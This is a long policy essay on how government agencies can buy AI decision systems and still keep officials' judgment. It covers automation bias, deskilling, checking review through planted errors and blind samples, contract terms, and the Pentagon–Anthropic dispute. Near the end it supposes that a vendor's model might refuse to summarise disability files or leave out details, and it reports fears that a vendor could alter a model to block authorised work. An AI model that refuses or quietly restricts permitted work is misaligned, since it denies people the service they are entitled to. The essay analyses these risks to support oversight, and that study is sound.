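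The regulators doubt that people will always use that time well. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their displays and notice when one malfunctions, but they cannot do this with an opaque model. Some may distrust all its output, and others may trust it so much that they stop being an effective backup. The regulators also point out that no method exists for calculating how likely an AI component is to fail. They suggest relying on the system around it, for example by having conventional software block any output outside a safe range.

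In 2025 and 2026, ONR tested some of these ideas in a "regulatory sandbox", an exercise in which regulators, licensees and AI specialists examine a proposed use before anyone deploys it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) applies the idea of an intelligent customer directly to AI. ONR says licensees should develop the in-house ability to assess AI systems, understand how they fail, and decide whether they are adequate. This takes both specialist knowledge of AI and detailed knowledge of the job, and ONR acknowledges that these skills are currently limited in the nuclear sector.

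ONR also wants licensees to settle several matters with their suppliers early. Updates must be traceable, and the licensee needs a way to decide how much to recheck after each one. A vendor may cite intellectual property to resist supplying evidence about its model or training data. The safety case should consider how relying on AI will affect staff skills over time, particularly where a person makes the final decision on the system's recommendation.

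One of the sandbox cases shows how limited human review can be. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C are interested in using AI to inspect X-ray images of welds. A radiographer would look at every image in which the AI found a serious defect, but only at a sample of those it cleared. The target is the current industry standard, which is to detect 90 percent of serious defects with 95 percent confidence.

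Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show serious defects. A model that finds 90 of them will leave ten among more than 9,000 cleared images. If the radiographer rechecks one cleared image in twenty, she will see, on average, 0.5 of the ten missed defects. Her review would deal well with false alarms but would catch few of the missed defects, which are the dangerous errors. The licensee would need another safeguard against those, or a reason to think that ten missed defects were tolerable.

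A second case, on sorting radioactive waste, includes such a safeguard. The AI picks out certain items by sight, currently with a detection performance of about 80 percent. A separate gamma detector, which doesn't use AI, then checks whether they are radioactive. Few decisions about grants or benefits have an equivalent check.

The sandbox report is not a formal regulatory position, and the 2024 principles are neither requirements nor guidance. The weld system is also an in-house project that uses a fixed model for a single task, which ONR considers easier to validate than generative AI. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about a general model bought from a vendor that keeps changing it, which is what many agencies now have.

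Adelard's advice to ONR is more pessimistic about human review. A person in the loop is effective only if she can recognise when to intervene and do so successfully. Adelard notes that organisations often include a human as a "liability sink", someone to take the blame for problems she may not be able to identify.

### Do people keep their own judgment?

"Automation bias" means relying too much on an automated recommendation and discounting evidence against it. Green (2022) argued influentially in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this bias defeats government oversight. He reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the role the policies give them, and that the policies therefore mainly make faulty algorithms look acceptable. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to AI, uses the term "rubber-stamping"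 for the pattern Green identified. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

Experiments with officials have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. People were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert in any of the experiments. In the second, participants were more willing to accept advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit decisions had just made them wary.

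These results are evidence against the idea that people defer more to machines than to human advisers. They do not show that the participants kept their own judgment, because someone who defers equally to an algorithm and a consultant is not exercising judgment in either case.

Studies of judges suggest that officials may also ignore a tool. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether judges saw an algorithm's risk assessment of the person arrested. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of cash bail decisions. In Kentucky, judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, according to a 2018 study summarised in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

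The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from medicine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions presented as coming from AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced often followed a wrong suggestion when they would probably have reached the right answer unaided.

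Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of the bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Yet in one trial reviewed in Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), wrong advice from a model still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Sánchez also describes cases in which AI clearly helped. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44 percent less reading to do. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors with access would have scored higher by deferring to it more.

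If accuracy were the only aim, an agency whose staff are often wrong might do well to let them follow a good model. But US procurement policy also protects the independent conclusions of officials who answer to the public, and greater accuracy does not make their conclusions independent. The two aims conflict most when the model is more accurate than the staff on average but occasionally makes errors they could have caught.

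How the work is arranged also affects whether people catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. SweetREX reportedly also made disagreeing take more effort than agreeing, since only disagreement required a written justification.

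The best-studied remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, this reduces over-reliance, but people prefer and trust designs that do not require it. An agency that chooses its review process based on staff preference may therefore choose a less effective one.

### Does skill survive when people stop doing the work?

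An official can record her own answer first only if she can still produce one. The most discussed evidence that AI may erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

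That is a large drop in a short time, but the study was not randomised. The patients or the doctors' workload might have changed between the two periods, and the researchers did not follow the doctors long enough to see whether the effect lasted. Sánchez classes the result as a signal that needs further testing.

A Norwegian trial has since not found the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent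 afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

This is reassuring but not conclusive. AI had no significant effect on the experienced doctors even while they used it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The experienced group's results are also statistically consistent with a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

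AI might even help beginners learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, but their retrospective study covered only six doctors.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the AI only marked possible growths on a screen. An official who used to write options papers and now approves a model's drafts no longer does the task at all, so she might lose more skill. Hospitals can notice a decline because they record how often each doctor finds a growth. Hardly any agencies keep a comparable record of how well their analysts work unaided, so an agency could be losing the skill for years before anyone noticed.

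### Does a more capable model make checking harder?

AI models can now do longer pieces of work, so reviewers have more to check. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would succeed half the time on tasks of about an hour. For Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, the figure was more than five hours. METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which it considers measurements with its current tasks unreliable.

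Models are also becoming more persuasive. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An official with the case file in front of her is harder to mislead than a member of the public in a conversation, but these results suggest that she should not treat a recommendation's persuasiveness as evidence that it is right.

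Researching an AI system's answers online may not protect an official from its mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged answers from a system they knew was right most of the time. In one, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In the other, seeing arguments for both possible answers helped people when the system was wrong, but the methods tested gave no overall advantage. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more promising results and concluded that its success probably depended on people knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

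A good reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. An official can open a bid at the cited page and see whether it contains the promised delivery date, even if a model spent hours comparing bids. On this view, more capable models might even make checking easier, because they can supply exact references and show their working.

The reply works only if officials have access to the underlying evidence and a standard of correctness that does not come from the model. It works well for dates, sums and quotations, but badly for omissions and priorities. Every reference in an options paper on portable heaters may be accurate even though the paper never mentions a limit on surface temperature, and no document can settle how many burns justify a higher price. Reserved functions consist largely of such choices, so the work that officials can easily check is often not the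 work that the rules are meant to protect.

A second AI system could look for omissions and errors, and it would not get tired. How much it helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. If each misses 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent will get past both if their misses are independent, but 10 percent will if they miss the same errors. The separate sets of diesel generators at Olkiluoto were similarly vulnerable to the same fault, because both sets had identical air coolers.

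Language models seem to share many errors. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found on one large set of test questions that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A customer comparing two systems therefore has to measure how often they fail together on its own cases, rather than assume that systems from different companies make different errors. It also needs a person who can decide which system is right when they disagree.

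### Telling real review from empty approval

An agency can collect evidence about whether its reviewers are exercising judgment, but each of the usual measures can mislead, especially those that are easiest to collect.

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate of zero over many cases is a reason to look closer, as it was in the humanities grants case. But a low rate may only mean that the model is good, and a higher rate is little proof of careful review. Suppose a model is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer overrides those 50. A careless reviewer who overrides 50 at random will catch two or three of the errors and reject about 47 correct recommendations, yet both reviewers have an override rate of 5 percent. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by rejecting something trivial.

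A very short time per case can show that an official did not review the work, since nobody can read a 400-page analysis in two minutes. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, because the official may have left the file open while doing something else, or spent an hour tidying the prose. A fall in reading time is not necessarily bad either, as the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with less reading. Auditors can learn most from the figure by comparing it with the length and difficulty of particular files, because an average can hide a hundred hard cases that officials processed as quickly as the easy ones.

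An agency could also plant errors, as suggested earlier for nuclear licensees. It would insert wrong recommendations into the normal flow of work, without telling reviewers when to expect them, and remove them before they affected anyone. This would come closer to routine conditions than an announced test. Airport security services already do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

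The test's result depends heavily on which errors the agency plants. Reviewers may catch every misspelt name but fail to notice when an option is missing. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, staff will probably be more alert than usual, and if they are rare, the agency will have little data. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 80 percent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. The agency also needs somebody who can invent realistic errors, and the test will not include mistakes the agency has never thought of.

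The last measure compares the model's recommendations with blind decisions, which officials make without seeing the recommendations. An agency can give each case in a random sample to two officials and show the recommendation to only one of them. If the officials who see the recommendations agree with the model much more often, the model is influencing them, and the agency can examine the cases where it was wrong to learn whether that influence is harmful. Blind decisions also keep some of the staff in practice, but it means doing part of the work twice.

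High agreement between the model and officials who decide cases without seeing its answer can be misleading. If each approves 90 percent of applications, they would agree on 82 percent of cases even if neither looked at the merits. They may also make the same mistake, perhaps because the model learned from the same office's past decisions. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, because competent officials often disagree with each other. The agency should measure how often they do before blaming the model or the reviewer. It should also have a third person who knows neither answer decide a sample of the disputed cases from the original file.

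## How an agency could buy an AI system and keep the decision

An agency that buys AI can apply the American and British rules together. The American rule identifies the decisions that officials must make themselves, and the British one makes an organisation show that it has people able to make them. No law requires this combination, but an agency could adopt most of it under powers it already has.

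Suppose a federal agency decides 20,000 disability claims a month and wants to buy a system that reads each claimant's file and recommends whether to pay. The agency is invented, and so are all the figures about it. To keep control of its decisions, it would:

1. split the claims work into activities;
2. mark the ones that officials must perform;
3. name the people who will specify, test and accept the system;
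4. write the contract terms;
5. test the competing systems before choosing one;
6. monitor the system it buys;
7. prepare to do without it.

### Dividing up the claims work

"Deciding disability claims" is too broad to classify, so the agency might divide it like this:

| Activity | What the system may do | What officials do |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Find and sort medical records | Ask for missing evidence |
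| Summarising the file | Draft a summary linked to the original pages | Read the pages behind any disputed point |
| Setting the criteria | Nothing | Decide, for example, how much weight a doctor's letter gets |
| Deciding the claim | Recommend an outcome | Reach the decision |
| Explaining the decision | Draft a letter | Make sure it gives the reasons they relied on |
| Hearing an appeal | Find records | Decide again without seeing the recommendation |

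The decision belongs to officials because the FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function covers value judgments about entitlements. An agency can more easily give up control of the criteria by accident. For example, the system might mark a claim as doubtful when its confidence score falls below 80 percent. If the agency uses that figure only because it was the vendor's default, the vendor has in effect decided how many claimants get a closer look.

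### Naming the people who can say no

The main federal rules on buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually cited as M-25-22. It applies to contracts advertised since the end of September 2025. Before buying, an agency must assemble a team from across the organisation. The suggested members include lawyers, budget staff, and specialists in IT, privacy, civil rights and programme evaluation. The list allows for others but does not mention the people who do the work now. The benefits agency should add an experienced claims officer, who may be the only member to notice that a system treats one good month as a recovery in someone with multiple sclerosis.

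The nuclear baseline attaches lasting responsibilities to posts, which makes it a better model than a team that meets before the purchase and may dissolve after it. The agency could name a senior claims officer to specify what a correct decision looks like, a statistician to design and run the tests, and the head of the claims programme to accept or reject the system. Each needs a deputy, making six people in total, so that one resignation does not remove the capability. Whoever accepts the system also needs the power to switch it off, and should not be the manager who promised the savings.

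### How many people the decisions take

Assume that an official needs 45 minutes to decide a claim unaided, and that each member of staff has 120 working hours a month.

| Way of working | Hours a month | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide every claim independently | 20,000 × 45 minutes = 15,000 | 125 |
| Officials approve each recommendation in six minutes | 20,000 × 6 minutes = 2,000 | About 17 |
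| Officials decide a blind sample of 1,476 claims | 1,476 × 45 minutes = 1,107 | About 9 |

With quick approvals, the agency would need 108 fewer posts. But if a proper decision takes 45 minutes, an official cannot read the file, weigh the evidence and reach an independent judgment in six minutes. She can check only the name, the dates and a few cited pages.

In a blind sample, officials decide randomly chosen claims without seeing what the system recommended. The usual formula for the number of claims is:

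n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected error rate, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. To estimate an error rate of 4 percent to within one percentage point, the agency needs 1.96² × 0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 0.01², or 1,476 claims after rounding up. The agency has to guess the 4 percent before it has any results. If the true rate were 10 percent, the same sample would have a margin of about 1.5 points.

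If officials disagree with the system on a tenth of the sample, having somebody else decide those claims again takes roughly one more person.

Reviewing the sample takes little work because it measures errors without correcting most of them. At a 4 percent error rate, the system would make 800 wrong recommendations a month, and the sample would contain about 59 of them. The other 741 would go to officials who have six minutes to spot each one.

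The agency could instead concentrate its officials' time on refusals, where a mistake does the most harm. A wrongly refused claimant may be too ill to appeal, whereas the agency can often stop a payment it should not have made. Approvals also require less discretion if officials have written down in advance what evidence is enough. If the system recommends refusing 30 percent of claims, having officials decide all 6,000 of those independently would take about 38 staff. Six-minute checks on the other 14,000 would take about 12, and the blind sample would bring the total to about 58.

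An official who receives only recommended refusals knows what the system recommended. Putting the blind sample in the same queue would reduce this problem a little, although most claims in the queue would still be recommended refusals. The agency could add more claims that the system recommended approving, but each would take 45 minutes.

### What a sample can miss

A sample of this size gives a good estimate of the overall error rate but may miss rare, grave mistakes. Suppose the system recommends cutting off someone who is dying four times a month. There is about a 74 percent chance that the sample includes none of those four claims. For errors like this, the agency needs a specific safeguard, such as a rule that sends every claim mentioning a terminal illness to an official.

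The sample will also contain too few claims from small groups to measure their error rates precisely. If 1 percent of claimants have a particular rare disease, the sample will contain about 15 of them. Three errors among those 15 would suggest an error rate of 20 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 45 percent. Even a rate of 20 percent would add only 0.2 points to the overall figure, too little to notice. The agency could have officials decide all of the group's claims for a month, which would take 150 hours for 200 claims.

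Larger samples cannot reveal mistakes that the staff and the system share, such as a long-standing misreading of a rule about part-time work. Successful appeals give some evidence of these errors, but only for claims that were appealed. The agency could also ask a lawyer or doctor from outside the office to decide a few dozen claims directly from the law.

### Testing before choosing a vendor

Under M-25-22, agencies must test vendors' proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The benefits agency could run each bidder's system on the same set of old claims.

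To establish the correct answers for the test, the agency could have two officials decide each claim again and a third settle their disagreements. It should not use its old decisions, because a system could then score well by repeating the agency's mistakes. For 1,476 claims, the two sets of decisions alone would occupy about 18 people for a month. That is a lot of work for one purchase, but the agency can use the same claims to test every later version. The set should include awkward files, such as those with missing pages or conditions that come and go.

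The memorandum also calls for test data that the vendor cannot see and that closely resemble the real cases. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it will receive the test claims as soon as the agency submits them. The agency can still withhold the correct answers and replace some of the claims each month with newly decided ones from the blind sample.

M-25-22 lets vendors do the testing themselves if the agency monitors them closely and gets enough detail to verify the results. An agency short of staff will want to use this option, but if it cannot run a test itself, it may also struggle to find the flaws in a vendor's test. The Post Office relied in a similar way on what Fujitsu said about its own software.

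### The contract terms that matter

GSA issued its own contract clause for large language models on 28 September 2026, after two drafts and much criticism from industry. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause as a class deviation from GSA's purchasing regulation, which makes it policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

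GSA's AI contract clause applies to GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, gave 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to GSA's schedule contracts, from which many agencies buy. An agency that buys outside GSA could copy the terms into its own contract.

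Neither the clause nor M-25-22 normally covers a contractor that uses AI only as an internal tool. Under M-25-22, however, agencies should consider whether vendors should disclose such use.

| Term | What the benefits agency needs | What the federal rules provide |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A description of how the vendor tested the system, and on what kinds of claim | M-25-22 requires contracts to detail the vendor's testing procedures |
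| Logs | The model version, evidence used and recommendation for every claim | GSA's clause requires an audit trail and a summary of recorded steps |
| Test access | The right to test with its own hidden claims at any time | M-25-22 requires regular testing; GSA's clause allows automated assessments |
| Notice of changes | Time to test a new version before it handles real claims | GSA's clause requires 30 days' notice of material changes |
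| Data rights | A ban on training other customers' models with claimants' files | Both prohibit this without the government's agreement |
| Portability | Records in a format that another vendor's system can read | GSA's clause requires export in open or standard formats |

The provision on logs has limits. MeriTalk notes that the summary covers the steps a system records, not the model's internal reasoning. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) adds that logs and metadata are not part of the "Data Outputs" that count as government data, so the agency should not assume that it owns them. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the vendor must also delete government data when the contract ends unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. Because a claimant might appeal a year later, the agency should require a copy of the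 log for each claim and store it with the file.

The notice periods also leave gaps. If a change makes the model less accurate or more biased, the contractor has seven calendar days to report it, and the benefits agency handles about 4,700 claims in that time. The government can suspend use of the model at any time, but it has to know something is wrong first. M-25-22 encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before they deploy a new version, and to return to the old version if the new one fails. The benefits agency should make both compulsory.

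The agency also has to be careful about what it pays for. Vought recommends performance-based contracts but warns agencies to check that their measures reflect their goals. A vendor paid per claim processed would have little reason to flag the difficult ones.

### Can an agency get these terms in a commercial purchase?

Goodwin and Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform, think that the usual way of buying AI prevents agencies from getting what they need. Most federal AI purchases use FAR Part 12, the rules for commercial products. Congress prompted these rules in 1994 to let agencies buy more like a business, and agencies must use them where they can. A vendor selling under Part 12 does not have to give the government broader rights than it gives other customers, so it can refuse if the government asks for more.

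According to Goodwin and Salem, agencies therefore cannot insist on audit logs or information about training data and model weights. That matters in rulemaking, where a court may ask whether the agency relied on improper factors. They think adding special AI clauses would leave the underlying problems in place. They would instead have agencies use FAR Part 15, which lets them negotiate tailored terms, whenever AI supports decisions that courts review under the Administrative Procedure Act. They accept that this process is slower and suggest streamlining it for AI.

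Commercial terms can attract more bidders as well as speed up a purchase. A vendor with millions of customers may be unwilling to maintain a separate version for one agency, and heavy requirements can drive away small firms and newcomers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and reduce the compliance burden. It also said the duties that the June draft passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. PSC's members have an obvious interest in lighter terms, but an agency has less control when it receives only one bid than when it can choose among five.

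Goodwin and Salem were writing about an earlier draft of GSA's clause. The final version gives the government an audit trail and notice of changes, and it overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's commercial agreements. A commercial purchase can therefore include some of what Goodwin and Salem thought it could not, if vendors are willing to sell on those terms. The clause does not give agencies the training data, but negotiating under Part 15 would not guarantee that either, because a vendor can still refuse.

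The benefits agency probably needs good tests on its own claims more than it needs training data. It could reasonably buy a standard model commercially if the vendor accepted the terms in the table, and negotiate separately for anything built to decide claims. An agency using a model to write regulations has a stronger reason to follow Goodwin and Salem, because it has no set of correctly written regulations to test against.

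### When a model changes or disappears

A nuclear licensee has to plan for losing a supplier. An agency that depends on a language model needs a similar plan, because vendors regularly replace and retire models while their customers are still using them.

Under GSA's clause, if the model's maker decides to retire it, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. The clause doesn't control how long the old model stays available. The benefits agency should therefore require a period in which both versions run, long enough to run the new one on the test set and settle any new disagreements.

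The agency also needs to know how many claims it could decide without the system. One person can decide 160 claims a month unaided. If the agency had kept only 26 people, 17 for quick approvals and nine for the blind sample, they could decide about 4,200 claims a month, and nearly 16,000 claimants would join the backlog each month. The 58 people in the mixed arrangement could decide about 9,300. They would also be better prepared, because they already spend most of their time deciding claims without the system's help.

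Neither arrangement could handle the claims for long, so the agency should decide in advance which claims come first and who else could help. It could rehearse by switching the system off for one day every three months. Ending the contract could also cost the agency money. Will reports that if the government terminates for cause, GSA's clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25 percent of the affected order.

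### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A vendor can also limit what customers do with a model. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), Anthropic refused to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it considered unsafe. The department insisted that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose.

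On 27 February, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic.

Two courts have since ruled on the department's actions under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found no sign that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in national security systems. But she accepted that the department could choose any AI vendor it liked.

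On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a case about a separate supply chain rule. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised under its contract. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

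The department's strongest argument is that the government should decide how a model is used, because voters can remove a government but not a software company, and an official in the middle of an operation cannot overrule a restriction built into a model. But a company is not normally obliged to supply a product for uses it considers dangerous, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. The rulings concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic, so they did not settle how far a vendor may restrict a government customer.

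Officials can decide whether to accept a restriction that is in the contract before award, but a vendor that can add restrictions later has something closer to a veto. GSA changed its position on such restrictions while drafting its clause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) notes that the March draft claimed a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", whereas the June draft confined the licence to the purposes defined in the contract.

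Buying elsewhere is also harder once an agency depends on a product. When Lin first temporarily blocked the designation in March, she said the department "could just stop using Claude". The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes the Washington Post's description of Claude as "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and still in use in the bombing campaign in Iran.

A vendor's ordinary safeguards could affect the benefits agency, even though the agency is unlikely to argue with a vendor about weapons. Disability files describe suicide attempts, assaults and drug use, and a general model might refuse to summarise some of these files or leave out important details. The agency should ask bidders to list their restrictions, include such files in the test set, and require notice before any restriction changes.

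### Cost, delay and paperwork

The mixed arrangement needs about 64 people, 58 to handle claims and six to specify, test and accept the system, compared with 17 for quick approvals. If each person costs $120,000 a year, the agency pays about $5.7 million more a year, or $24 a claim. It still needs about half as many people as deciding every claim independently would. Whether the extra $24 is worth paying depends on how many wrong decisions the additional people prevent, which the blind sample would help to estimate.

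The agency would probably find its claims officers more easily than its statistician, who could earn more at a technology company. Not every agency needs all of that expertise itself. M-25-22 requires GSA to run a shared store of contract language and other resources, and several agencies could share a testing team. Each would still need its own senior claims officer, because they could not share the knowledge of what makes a disability decision correct.

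Delay is a more serious objection, because claimants wait while the agency tests. If the current backlog is six months and a decent system would cut it to one, some people will lose their homes because of the time spent testing. The agency can reduce the delay by preparing its test set before it asks for bids, and by starting with uses that need less scrutiny. A tool that sorts medical records by date does not need a month of testing. But an agency under pressure to clear a backlog will be tempted to classify every use as low-risk.

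The procedure could also turn into paperwork. Homeland Security officials certified that they had enough staff to oversee contractors without calculating how many they needed, and the benefits agency could easily sign a similar form. Some evidence is harder to produce without doing the work, such as the results of a blind sample, a new version the agency rejected, or the number of claims its staff decided on a day when the system was off. A determined manager could fake these too, but would have to invent data rather than just sign an overly optimistic form.

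### Who could inspect the agency?

Even if the benefits agency followed all seven steps, it would still be judging its own competence. A UK nuclear licensee has to convince ONR of its competence, and ONR can refuse to let it reorganise. An inspector with similar powers could pick twenty recently refused claims and ask the officials who signed the refusals to explain their reasons without the system's summary. She could also ask the head of the claims programme what test result would make him switch the system off.

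The inspector's most useful power would probably be over staff cuts. An agency can stop using software within a day, but it might need years to replace a hundred experienced claims officers. Under a rule like Licence Condition 36, the benefits agency could not go from 125 people to 17 until it had shown that the 17 could still judge the claims. The inspector would not have to approve every new model, which would be impractical because models change so often.

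This outside check is probably the part of the British system that American agencies lack most, but it is not enough by itself. Outside reviewers examined the NDA's Magnox competition repeatedly, in visits of a few days, and did not prevent its failure. An inspector can expose a lack of expertise but cannot supply it. The power to stop a system also has to allow for the people who depend on it. Shutting down the benefits system altogether would leave claimants unpaid, so the inspector should be able to order something narrower, such as independent decisions on all refusals.

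No existing US body fits the role well. GAO has the independence and the experience, but it works for Congress. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive powers to GAO's head, because Congress can remove that official. OMB has more influence over agencies, since it reviews their budgets and already receives their waivers from the rules on high-impact AI. But it is also responsible for getting agencies to adopt AI faster.

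Inspectors general may be the best starting point. They work inside agencies, can demand documents, and report to both Congress and the agency's head. But they can only recommend changes, and the President can dismiss them, as President Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. Congress could give their findings more force by attaching a condition to an agency's funding. For example, it could bar the benefits agency from spending money on AI recommendations to refuse claims, or cutting its claims staff because of them, until the agency's inspector general has published a finding that its officials can judge the system's output.

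Most inspectors general would need technical help to make such a finding. One team could serve all of them, which would take fewer scarce experts than hiring separately for each agency. The team could also keep a set of test claims that neither the vendor nor the agency had seen.
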